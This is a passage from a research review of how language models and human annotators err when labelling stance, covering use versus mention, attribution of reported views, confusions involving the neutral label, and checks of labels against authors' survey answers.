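The researchers next tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction. They added to the prompt a definition of use and mention, and an instruction that mentioning hateful or misleading language does not make a text hateful or misleading. They also told the model to think step by step and gave it worked examples that identified the language as used or mentioned before giving a label. They tested the examples and the instruction separately to see which parts mattered.

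| Prompt | Hate speech: rebuttals mislabelled | Hate speech: detected | Misinformation: rebuttals mislabelled | Misinformation: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Worked examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Definition and instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

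The full prompt cut false alarms by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation, while detection fell by 2.4 percentage points in each case. This is stronger evidence than the overlap between the two errors, because the researchers changed how the model handled mentions and the harmful labels became rarer.

Part of the gain may have another explanation. The added instruction specified how the researchers wanted rebuttals labelled. GPT-4 may already have identified some of them as rebuttals but labelled them harmful because they repeated harmful words. Researchers who prompt a model for stance face the same ambiguity if they don't specify how to label reported views.

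The study also has no human baseline, so we don't know how many of the rebuttals people would have misread. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also struggled to tell someone mentioning a fact from someone stating an opinion. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The most important limit for stance detection is that every text in the data that mentions harmful language also opposes it. None is a neutral report like (b), so a model could do well by learning to spot disagreement.

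Neutral description may be a more common source of error than counterspeech. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and classified by hand a sample of 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged as hateful. Descriptive statements outnumbered counterspeech for all five services, making up 9% to 35% of these errors, compared with 6% to 9% for counterspeech. The shares partly reflect how many texts of each kind the datasets contained, so they don't show that a description is more likely than counterspeech to be wrongly flagged.

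### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment on current models, but later work tests for some of the same weaknesses. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from 2026 on HateCheck, a set of short hateful and harmless sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than identically worded statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Differences between groups in false alarms, which are closer to the errors on rebuttals, largely disappeared when only the group's name varied. Some of the gaps between groups in GPT-4's errors may therefore reflect how the rebuttals were worded.

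Strictly telling a model to ignore quoted material can also make it miss too many texts that do express the author's own view. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro several moderation rules. One covered only texts whose author had a harmful orientation, and excluded quotation, criticism, reporting and neutral discussion. On a large set of online comments, GPT-5.2 found 33% of the texts that broke this rule and Gemini found 25%. Under a different rule about offensive wording, the models mostly made the opposite error, flagging mild, joking or quoted language that the rule was meant to allow.

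The low figures depend on an answer key that GPT-4.1 helped to produce. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 for harmful subject matter, for approval of the harm, and for neutrality, which included criticism and quotation. A text broke the rule if its scores for subject matter and approval were both above 3 and approval exceeded neutrality by more than 2. Five people labelled 200 of the texts under the same rule. Pairs of them agreed 71% of the time, and on average they agreed with the key 80% of the time, so some of the models' apparent misses may be errors in the key. The loss also varied by dataset. On OpenAI's own moderation data, GPT-5.2 found 90% of the texts that broke the rule and Gemini found 80%.

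Definitions may help less when the difficulty is not about attribution. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the insulted groups have reclaimed. Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The general-purpose models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The task also differs from attribution, because a person who reclaims a slur uses the word rather than mentioning it, and whether that use is hostile depends on who is speaking.

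Together, these results suggest that a researcher should write a rule for reported and rejected views into the prompt, then test it on texts that endorse the target as well as texts that don't. A model that had stopped labelling any text as an endorsement would still score well on rebuttals alone.

### Finding the right source

A harmful-or-not label can't show whether a model identifies whose view a text contains. Murzaku and Rambow tested this more directly in seven language models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. They used 280 sentences from FactBank, a collection in which Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky had annotated the commitments of authors and nested sources.

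For each sentence, a language model had to find every event, name every source, and label each source's commitment to each event as true, probably true, probably false, false or unknown. In the better of two set-ups, the researchers trained a smaller model to mark the events, and the language model did the rest. An answer counted as correct only if the source, event and commitment all matched the annotation.

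o1 had the best F1 for the author's commitments, at 78.9 out of 100, and DeepSeek R1 had the best for nested sources, at 25.3. Despite this gap, the errors don't support the conclusion that models can tell what authors believe but are very bad at telling what anyone else believes.

Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring. FactBank identifies a source by a single word, which for a company is usually the last word of its name. In the Trurit sentence the expected source is "Inc.". Without a correction, a model that answers "Trurit Inc." has identified the right company but gets no credit, and the mismatch lowers both precision and recall. Murzaku and Rambow used GPT-4o to convert source names to FactBank's format, which raised DeepSeek R1's nested score from 17.5 to 25.3. When they had GPT-4o compare the model's names with the correct ones, the score rose to 27.1.

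Even after the conversion, most of the remaining errors involved matching sources and events. Murzaku and Rambow sorted DeepSeek R1's 326 errors on nested sources into four kinds:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong source | 123 |
| Missed an event | 77 |
| Marked something that was not an annotated event | 73 |
| Right source and event, wrong commitment | 53 |

The appendix swaps the last two counts, so the model misjudged commitment in either 53 or 73 cases, 16% or 22% of the errors. Some of these errors also reflect FactBank's convention of usually treating future events as unknown, even for the person who predicts them. If Mary says that something will happen, her commitment is labelled unknown under this convention, although most readers would say that she asserts it. The mayor's commitment in (b) would be labelled unknown too. FactBank would correctly attribute the claim to the mayor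 but would not record that the mayor is confident about it, let alone that the mayor favours the ban.

Many of these errors don't matter for stance detection, because the researcher chooses the target and the model doesn't have to decide whether a noun such as "acquisition" or "construction" counts as an event. The source errors matter a great deal, however. Murzaku and Rambow write that the most common one was naming the author when the correct answer was a nested source, such as crediting a reporter with the mayor's opinion. Their appendix lists 50 errors involving the author, but its labels suggest the reverse mistake, so it is hard to say how often the model wrongly named the author.

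The author score of 78.9 doesn't settle the question either, because it covers all the events in a sentence, including ones like "said", to which the author is plainly committed. A model could get most of these right and still often mark a reported claim as the author's own. Murzaku and Rambow do not report how often a model answers "true" for the author when the correct answer is "unknown", which would be a more useful number.

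### "Says" and "knows"

Whether an author commits to a reported claim often depends on the verb. "The mayor says the car ban will save lives" only attributes the claim to the mayor, whereas "The mayor knows the car ban will save lives" also commits the writer to it, because nobody can know something false. "The mayor doesn't know that the ban will save lives" still suggests that it will, but "The mayor didn't say that the ban will save lives" doesn't suggest either outcome.

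*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews the linguistic research on this problem. That research includes CommitmentBank, a 2019 dataset by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser, which records how a speaker's commitment to a claim varies when the claim appears under a negation, in a question, in a conditional, or with a modal verb such as "might". In another 2019 study, Alexis Ross and Ellie Pavlick used 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs and found that both people and the language model BERT tended to treat the claim after the verb as true. People may therefore read "says" less carefully than the definitions in this section require, and annotators who label whatever a reader would infer may sometimes treat the mayor's claim as established.

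Reporting verbs alone don't reliably show whether a writer is committed to a claim. The top systems in the Fake News Challenge tended to treat "said" as a sign of mere discussion. This works for (b) but fails for "The mayor says the car ban will save lives, and the mayor is right", where the writer uses the same verb and endorses the claim.

Current models do respond to the difference between a statement and a report. Jhang gave 15 model configurations a short description of a scene and asked how likely a further statement about it was. Jhang then added one sentence that made the statement more or less likely, and asked again. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, and news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The added sentence followed "Here is something else you learned" half the time and "Someone said that" the other half.

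When the new sentence was stated as fact, the models' estimates moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. In 13 of the 15 configurations, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the sentence was reported as something somebody had said. The other two showed no reliable difference. Most of the models therefore responded to the wording but still gave an anonymous report most of the weight of a fact. That may be reasonable, because people usually tell the truth about such things, and there were no human answers for comparison. But believing a report is different from thinking that its author endorses it, and a classifier has to keep the two apart even when the reported claim is obviously true.

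### Summaries that drop the source

A reported view can also lose its attribution before the text reaches the classifier. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM as tools journalists might use to query documents. They gave the tools 10, 100 or 300 documents from a collection of 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

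Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they made up descriptions of a document's purpose or audience, or turned attributed opinions into plain statements. Hagar and colleagues call the latter "attribution drift". In one case, a tool presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" without saying who held that view. NotebookLM, which cites passages for its answers, made fewer unsupported statements than the other two, but it also lost attributions.

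The study is small. One researcher annotated all the answers, which concerned a single topic, and the study gives no separate count of lost attributions. It shows that widely used tools from 2025 made this mistake, but not how often.

Researchers who summarise long documents before labelling them should still take this error seriously, because a summary can present someone else's view as the author's. Suppose a newspaper article contains (b), and its summary reads "The car ban will save lives", which is the author's assertion (c). A classifier that labels the summary "favor" has labelled the text it received correctly, so checking it against people who read the same summaries won't reveal the problem. The annotators need to read the original articles.

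Lost attributions also complicate research on the opinions of language models. If a model drops "the mayor says" from a summary, the summary supports the ban in the model's own voice. This counts as endorsement under the definition of expressed position, although the opinion came from a document the user supplied. To find out whether the position is the model's default, researchers can ask for a summary of a comparable article that quotes the ban's opponents. If the new summary opposes the ban just as flatly, the model is repeating the views in the articles without attributing them.

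## Which stance labels language models confuse

Anyone counting endorsements needs to know which wrong labels a model tends to return, as well as how many. If a model labels the council notice (a) as favor, it adds a false supporter. If it labels the petition (d) as neutral, it misses a real one. If it labels the warning about shops (e) as favor, it adds a false supporter and misses an opponent. A single F1 score does not distinguish these errors.

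### Why neutral can be the easiest label or the hardest

Li and colleagues tested five models on two datasets. VAST contributed 3,006 English texts, and ZS-CSD contributed 2,584 Chinese conversations, in which the model had to label the last message. The models included Jev, a system from TypeSafe AI that only chooses from a fixed list of answers. The F1 scores for each label were:

| Model | VAST: favor | VAST: against | VAST: neutral | ZS-CSD: favor | ZS-CSD: against | ZS-CSD: neutral |
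|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.3 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 64.0 |
| Jev | 72.7 | 77.1 | 83.9 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.8 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 65.5 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 42.5 | 55.6 | 61.4 |

On VAST, every model did best on the neutral label. On the Chinese conversations, the two strongest models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, did worst on neutral, while DeepSeek and Qwen still did best on it.

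The reversal probably comes from what the neutral class contains. Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown, who built VAST in 2020, created most of its neutral examples automatically by pairing a reader's comment with a topic from elsewhere in the dataset and checking that the topic's words did not appear in the comment. A model can label such a pair correctly by detecting that the comment is unrelated to the topic. In ZS-CSD, a neutral message is usually a reply in a conversation, so it is more likely to discuss the target without taking a side. The datasets also differ in language and format, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

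GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the Chinese conversations. It confused favor with against only 35 times, and the other 620 errors all involved neutral. Li and colleagues do not separate neutral messages labelled as taking a side from the reverse, but their figures give a minimum for the first kind. F1 for a label equals 2C/(2C + E), where C is the number of texts correctly given the label and E is the number of errors involving it. GPT-5.6's F1 for neutral was 0.587, so with 620 errors it labelled 440 neutral messages correctly. The same calculation shows that DeepSeek labelled 742 correctly, so the dataset has at least 742 neutral messages. GPT-5.6 therefore labelled at least 302, or 41%, of the neutral messages as favor or against.

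DeepSeek erred in the other direction. By similar arithmetic, it labelled at least 1,227 messages neutral when at most 1,060 were, and at most 514 favor when at least 803 were. Researchers who used these two models to count supporters in the same conversations would get very different totals.

All five models scored lower when the target was a full claim, such as "The city needs the car ban", than when it was a noun phrase, such as "the car ban". GPT-5.6's macro-F1 was 70.7 for claims and 78.0 for noun phrases.

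### Neutral text labelled as taking a side

If the explanation is right, models should also struggle with neutral sentences in other collections where every text is about the target. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on one such collection, which Reuver and colleagues had used with BERT. Its sentences are labelled "for", "against" or "no argument". GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy with single prompts, at 78.0%.

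The most frequent error was to label a non-argument as an argument. Pietroń and colleagues sorted the errors of the three best models into six types, one for each way of mistaking one label for another. The largest type for every topic was a non-argument labelled as taking a side:

| Topic | Side most often assigned to non-arguments | Share of all errors on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | Against | 43.2% |
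| Marijuana legalisation | For | 33.0% |
| Abortion | Against | 32.3% |
| Gun control | Against | 32.3% |
| Cloning | Against | 31.2% |
| Minimum wage | For | 30.3% |
| School uniforms | Against | 29.4% |
| Nuclear energy | Against | 28.8% |

These shares overstate the tendency somewhat, because 56% of the sentences are non-arguments, which gives a model more chances to get them wrong. But every model had the same number of chances, and GPT-5.2 and DS70B (a version of Llama 3.3) leaned towards this error much more than OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

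Pietroń and colleagues suggest that models associate each topic with a common position in public debate and assign that position to sentences that merely describe the topic. One mislabelled sentence describes how little death-penalty law had changed since the Supreme Court acknowledged its defects in the early 1970s. Another mentions that doctors can prescribe cocaine although cartels control its production, and gpt-oss-120b labelled this sentence an argument for legalising marijuana. Of the death-penalty non-arguments that gpt-oss-120b mislabelled, it labelled two-thirds as arguments against the death penalty. A model that does this might label the council notice (a) as favor or against, depending on what people usually write about car bans.

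The wording of the prompt also affects which labels get confused. Pietroń and colleagues compared four prompts. A long one that spelled out a thesis and asked for a one-letter answer produced the most non-arguments labelled as support. Another long prompt, which asked for the answer in words, produced the most even spread of errors.

In about 1,220 cases, gpt-oss-120b made the opposite error, labelling a factual or statistical statement neutral when the annotators had called it an argument. One such sentence reports a 2003 study in which students at schools without uniforms had higher opinions of themselves. The annotators labelled it an argument against uniforms, which is reasonable if the label should show which side the evidence helps. But the model's label is at least as good if it should show what the author endorses, because the sentence reports a finding much as (b) reports the mayor's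 claim.

Models also had trouble with sentences that concede a point before making another. In one, the writer strongly supports the right to own guns but wants something done to keep them out of the wrong hands, and gpt-oss-120b labelled the sentence neutral. The mixed verdict (g), "The car ban is badly designed, and we still need it", has the same structure.

Some of the supposed errors are disputable. One annotator re-examined 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original labels, and sided with the model on 87 (20%), leaving 355 errors. The annotator did not re-examine sentences on which the model and the labels agreed, so the review could only raise GPT-5.2's measured accuracy.

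### News sharers counted as supporters

Labelling a neutral text as favor is the most damaging confusion for an endorsement count. In *POLITISKY24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with users of the social network Bluesky. For each user, they retrieved the five posts that seemed most supportive of Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and the five that seemed most opposed. A language model then labelled the user's stance toward that politician. Three experts labelled 446 users for comparison.

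The best model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3, agreed with the experts on 81% of the labels. It correctly labelled 91.4% of the users who opposed a politician, 75.7% of those in favour and 66.8% of those who were neither. It labelled 19.2% of the "neither" users as supporters and 14.0% as opponents. The users it wrongly labelled as supporters had typically quoted a candidate or shared favourable news without adding an opinion.

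The prompt may have caused part of this. The experts' guidelines required "neither" for people who share news without expressing a personal opinion, but the model's prompt does not contain that rule. The prompt allows "neither", but its answer template for users with relevant posts shows only "against" and "favor". A user who only shares news about Harris has relevant posts, so the template steers the model away from "neither", the correct answer.

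Some of the experts' labels are also debatable. One user hated Harris but planned to vote for her because they thought her government would be easier to deal with than Trump's. The experts labelled this "neither", and the model labelled it "favor". Someone who wants to predict votes would prefer the model's label.

Rostami and colleagues chose the 446 users from people who had used particular hashtags, many of which were partisan. These users probably have clearer views than most, so the error rates may not apply to the roughly 8,000 other users the model later labeled.

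### Too many disagreements in replies

In conversations, the more common mistake can be to label a reply as opposition when it isn't. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on how replies respond to posts, using 3,482 post-reply pairs from X, all with images. The seven possible labels include agree, disagree, elaborates and neutral. Two annotators who labelled a subset of 600 pairs had a kappa of 0.74.

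Across the models, 79.3% of the disagreeing replies received the right label. But the models also applied the "disagree" label to 39.6% of the replies that agreed, 37.5% of those that elaborated on the post, and 58.7% of those that annotators considered impossible to classify. Ding and colleagues conclude that models tend to choose a label that takes a side, especially "disagree", when the evidence is ambiguous or indirect. Such evidence is common, since more than half the replies express their stance through sarcasm, memes or other non-literal means.

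These percentages combine strong and weak models, whose accuracy ranged from 43% to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, had a macro-F1 of only 42.2, so its accuracy came mostly from the common labels. The labels also describe stance toward the post being answered rather than toward a policy. If the post supports the car ban, an agreeing reply that a model labels "disagree" would be wrongly counted as opposing the ban.

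### Whether reasoning helps

Li and colleagues switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many models write before answering, in all four general-purpose models. They also gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts per request and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25. Both choices may have lowered the scores, though results from other models suggest that reasoning helps unevenly.

In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the largest Qwen3-VL model was 63.0% accurate in its reasoning version and 53.4% accurate in its ordinary version. For a much smaller Qwen3-VL model, the reasoning version was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. Ding and colleagues do not report whether the reasoning versions produced fewer false disagreements.

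Pietroń and colleagues asked Llama models to reason step by step. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 72.5% to 76.8% on the sentences about controversial topics. On a second dataset, taken from debate websites, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%, and every other Llama model also got worse. DS70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, was more accurate than the original on both datasets, but it was also one of the two models most prone to labelling non-arguments as arguments. Reasoning may therefore raise overall accuracy without removing the error that inflates counts of opinionated texts.

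### A classifier that rarely misses neutral text

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, trained a classifier that had little difficulty with neutral texts. They wanted to balance the documents that a search system passes to a language model, so that the documents cover both sides of an issue. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relatively small language model, on 738 documents in favor of some position, 740 against and 420 neutral, covering 42 topics. They always tested it on topics absent from its training data.

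The classifier's F1 was 0.973 on neutral documents, 0.856 on favorable ones and 0.848 on opposing ones. Most of its errors were confusions between favor and against. For example, it labelled two documents supporting voting machines as opposed to them, because they argued for the machines by attacking online voting. One begins "Expert consensus condemns the alternative". Negative words about a rival misled the classifier in the same way that tone misleads classifiers that ignore the target.

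This result is less of an exception than it seems, because the classifier could separate neutral documents from the rest by recognising an encyclopedia's style. The neutral documents come from Wikipedia, whereas the others appear to come from ProCon, a website that lists arguments for and against policies. Yang and colleagues added an encyclopedia-style paraphrase of every document to the data, which should have weakened this cue, but the original documents still came from two very different sources. A better test would use neutral and partisan texts from the same source, such as a newspaper's reports and opinion columns on the car ban.

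### Dialect and simple writing

Errors can also depend on how someone writes. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) compared five models, including GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama and Mistral. They used software to sort tweets about American politicians into African American English and Standard American English. They sorted other tweets and debate posts into four levels of difficulty with a readability formula. The prompt allowed only two answers, "favor" or "against".

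They measured the gap in recall between groups, separately for supporters and opponents. If a model finds 80% of the opponents who write in one dialect and 70% of those who write in the other, the gap is 0.10. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was:

| Model | Dialect | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.12 |
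| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The dialect gaps are too small to mean much. The software found only 339 tweets in African American English, about 57 for each combination of three politicians and two stances. With so few tweets, chance alone would produce average gaps of around 0.05. Dubreuil and colleagues report "very little bias" for dialect, although FLAN-T5 was somewhat better at finding opposition to Trump in African American English.

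Readability had larger effects on some topics. On marijuana, most models were more likely to find opposition in difficult posts than in simply written ones. For Mistral, the gap reached 0.4. Most models also tended to label difficult texts as favorable to Barack Obama. Such models would overcount marijuana supporters among people who write simply. These models are several generations old, and GPT-5.6 may not make the same errors, but a researcher can check by comparing its error rates for easy and difficult texts.

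### Reluctance to label strong opinions

Social-desirability bias is the tendency, seen in survey respondents, to give an answer that seems acceptable instead of an accurate one. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for it in three small open models used as annotators: Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Zephyr and Mistral made opposite errors on harmful language. Zephyr failed to flag 72.9% of offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60.4% of harmless tweets as hate speech.

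On 280 tweets about abortion, however, all three underestimated opposition. Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of the tweets against, 16.4% favor and 16.1% none. Kotte tried four prompts, and none of them brought any model's share of "against" labels close to 67.5%:

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction only | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Stressing safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
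| Describing the model as a function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

Reasoning helped Mistral but hurt Qwen2.5, which again suggests that its effect depends on the model. Kotte reports that the missing opponents tended to be labeled "none", but gives no figures for the share of "favor" labels, so the effect on a count of supporters is unknown.

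One possible explanation is social desirability bias, a tendency to avoid labeling text with a strong opinion. Another is that opposition to abortion is often implicit, as when someone writes about the rights of the unborn without mentioning abortion, and a weak model may miss the connection. Kotte tested one political topic, so the study can't separate the two explanations. A comparison with equally implicit tweets about an uncontroversial subject would help to do so.

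### Favourable coverage taken as partisanship

Models may also give too much weight to how warmly a text describes a person or party. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, took 9,830 news articles from AllSides, a company whose experts rate the political slant of news, and compared the company's left, centre and right labels with those from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini, and a copy of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task.

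Llama 3.3 also scored each article's sentiment toward the topics it covers, from −1 to +1. Chatterjee then used double machine learning to estimate how much sentiment affects the label. One model predicts an article's label from its topics, and another predicts its sentiment from the same topics. The method then measures how far the part of the sentiment that topics don't explain accounts for the part of the label they don't explain. This keeps the effect of topic choice from being mistaken for an effect of sentiment.

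Warmth toward Trump or the Republican Party moved labels to the right, and warmth toward Democratic politicians moved them to the left. The experts showed the same pattern, but the effects were two to three times larger for the two models without fine-tuning. For 1,424 articles about Trump, Chatterjee compared articles at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sentiment toward him. On a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2, the warmer coverage moved the label rightward by:

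- 0.135 for the experts
- 0.158 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini
- 0.255 for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini
- 0.316 for Llama 3.3

The experts' figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.270, which includes the estimate for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini. Llama's sentiment scores may also have inflated its result, since misreading an article's tone could affect both the score and the label. The method did not change the sentiment of any article, so warm coverage may come with other signs of a political position that the method did not control for. An experiment that rewrote the same report in a warmer tone would give stronger evidence that tone affects the label.

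Political slant differs from stance toward a target, but the error would carry over. A model might label a cheerful report on the opening of a car-free street "favor" when experts would label it "neutral". Fine-tuning on expert labels brought the effect close to the experts' own and raised macro-F1 from 50.1 to 72.5, so a few thousand labelled examples may be worth their cost.

### How each error changes a count of endorsements

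The same model can make several of these errors at once, and some of them cancel out in a total. Taken one at a time, they have these effects on the number of texts or people labelled as endorsing the target:

| Error | Where it appears | Effect on the count of endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text labelled favor | Pietroń and colleagues, on marijuana and the minimum wage; Rostami and colleagues, on people who share news | Too high |
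| Neutral text labelled against | Pietroń and colleagues, on the other six topics | Unchanged, but support looks smaller relative to opposition |
| Supporting text labelled neutral | Li and colleagues, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Too low |
| Opposing text labelled neutral | Kotte, on abortion | Unchanged, but support looks larger relative to opposition |
| Agreement labelled disagreement | Ding and colleagues | Too low |
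| Favor and against confused | Li and colleagues, for Jev and Qwen3.8-Flash; Yang and colleagues | Either way, depending on which side is larger and which confusion is more frequent |
| Simple or difficult writing taken as a sign of stance | Dubreuil and colleagues | Depends on the topic; too high for marijuana among people who write simply |
| Too much weight on warm or hostile coverage | Chatterjee | Too high where coverage is warm, too low where it is hostile |

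## Stance read from text compared with authors' survey answers

Annotators and classifiers read the same words, so they can both be wrong about the author's view. To check the labels on 100 people's posts about the car ban, a researcher can ask each person whether they support it and compare the answers with the labels.

How to interpret a mismatch depends on what the label is supposed to measure. The reporter who writes (b), "The mayor says the car ban will save lives", may privately want the ban and truthfully say so in the survey. Neutral is still the right label because the sentence doesn't express the reporter's own position, but a classifier that wrongly labelled it favor would match the survey. Survey answers therefore test labels of private attitudes directly, but labels of expressed positions only indirectly. They test expressed positions better when authors answer the same question,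 at the same time and before the same audience as when they wrote.

### Tweets and survey answers from the same people

For Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, the starting point was a repeated online survey of about 20,000 Americans at a time, which invited respondents to give their Twitter handles. About 14% did. The researchers chose four targets (Donald Trump, Covid lockdowns, masks and vaccines) and turned the survey answers into three labels:

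| Target | Pro | Anti | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Votes for Trump (32%) | Votes for Biden (60%) | Unsure (8%) |
| Masks | Follows mask advice closely (66%) | Calls masks ineffective or ignores the advice (15%) | Everyone else (18%) |
| Lockdowns | Scores 14–16 on four approval questions (60%) | Scores 4–6 (3%) | Scores 7–13 (37%) |
| Vaccines | Vaccinated or extremely likely to be (43%) | Extremely unlikely to be (14%) | Everyone in between (44%) |

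For each target, they sampled one tweet per person, drawing as evenly as they could from the three survey groups and from people who tweeted rarely, moderately and often. This gave 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets themselves to protect the respondents' privacy. For each tweet, two of them judged whether the author was pro, anti or neutral and rated their confidence. They were to choose "very confident" only when the tweet stated a stance explicitly.

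The two readers agreed on almost every tweet when both were very confident. When only one was very confident, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.7 and 0.9. At least one reader was very confident about 72% of the mask tweets, 60% of the vaccine tweets and 52% of the Trump tweets. Neither was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and alpha for those was only 0.40.

About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom also thought lockdowns were necessary. One person had retweeted a widely shared post about a study that found staying at home with children more stressful than going to work. Like (e), "The car ban will ruin the shops", the post complains about one consequence of a policy, and readers can't tell from it whether the person who retweeted it opposed lockdowns.

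Joseph and colleagues then compared the labels with the survey, leaving out tweets on which either reader was "not at all" confident. Respondents who opposed Trump, supported masks or vaccines, or took either side on lockdowns almost always received the matching label (high recall). Precision, which the researchers calculated without the neutral respondents, varied by label. Over 90% of the people labelled pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown had given the matching answer, but about 30% of those labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump, had given the opposite answer.

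The precision figures partly reflect the even sampling, which gave opponents of vaccines a larger share than they had in the survey. If the sample had equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and readers recognised nearly all the suporters, then a 30% error rate among pro-vaccine labels means that readers mistook about four in ten opponents for supporters (0.3/0.7 = 0.43). In the survey, 43% of respondents supported vaccines and 14% opposed them. If readers misread opponents at the same rate in that population, about 12% of the pro-vaccine labels would be wrong (14 × 0.43 = 6, and 6/(43 + 6) = 12%). A random sample of tweets would therefore produce a smaller share of false supporters than 30%, although readers would still misread many opponents.

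Readers identified almost none of the survey's neutral respondents on any target. The study's design partly explains this. The researchers told readers to mark themselves "not at all" confident when a tweet gave no sign of its author's stance, then excluded those tweets, which were the most likely to be labelled neutral. Many of the survey's neutral respondents also leaned one way. Someone who gave lockdowns 3 out of 4 on all four questions scored 12, which counted as neutral, as did being "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated. If someone who was somewhat likely to get vaccinated tweeted in favour of vaccines, a pro-vaccine label was reasonable.

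### Time, constructs and errors

Joseph and colleagues give three causes for the mismatches, the first of which is the time between the survey answers and the tweets. They collected most of the survey answers about masks in May and June 2020, but most of the tweets came after masks had become a partisan issue in July. Most vaccine tweets were by people who were getting vaccinated, some of whom had said in the survey months earlier that they were unlikely to do so. A person's tweet and survey answer could both have been accurate at the time they were given.

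To test whether time explained all of the mismatch between people's survey answers and the labels on their tweets, the researchers also measured how often a person's answers agreed across two rounds of the survey. Both kinds of agreement fell as the time gap grew, but at every gap, two survey answers matched each other substantially more often than a survey answer matched a tweet's label. Some of this difference is expected, because a person who answers the same question twice also repeats any misunderstanding of it. Even so, changes of mind can't explain all of the mismatch.

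The second cause is that surveys and tweets measure different things. A survey collects answers at regular intervals from everyone on its list, including people who are still undecided. People tweet when they have something to say, usually during an election or a vaccination drive, and often after they have made up their minds. They may also adapt to what is acceptable on the platform. Where the labels and the survey disagreed, the label was consistently more liberal. The researchers suggest that the left lean of Twitter's users affected which views people were willing to post. They can't rule out that the five readers, whom they describe as fairly homogeneous, also tended to read ambiguous tweets as more liberal.

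The third cause is error by both respondents and readers. Some respondents may have given somebody else's Twitter handle, although the researchers removed obvious fakes. The instructions told readers to assume that the user had retweeted any tweet that did not seem to come from a person, such as one from a newspaper. Readers could also infer support for vaccines from support for masks, because the two usually go together. That is a reasonable guess about a person, but the tweet itself may not mention vaccines.

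### Submissions to the EU on regulating AI

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, avoided much of the problem of time by taking text and survey answers from the same submissions. Companies, public bodies, NGOs and citizens sent these to European Commission consultations on regulating artificial intelligence between February 2020 and April 2021. Of 857 submissions, 348 contained both free text and answers to questions about AI safety, AI's effect on people's rights, and the importance of explainability (people being able to find out how a system reached its decision). The language model Qwen3.5-397B read each text and scored it from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects.

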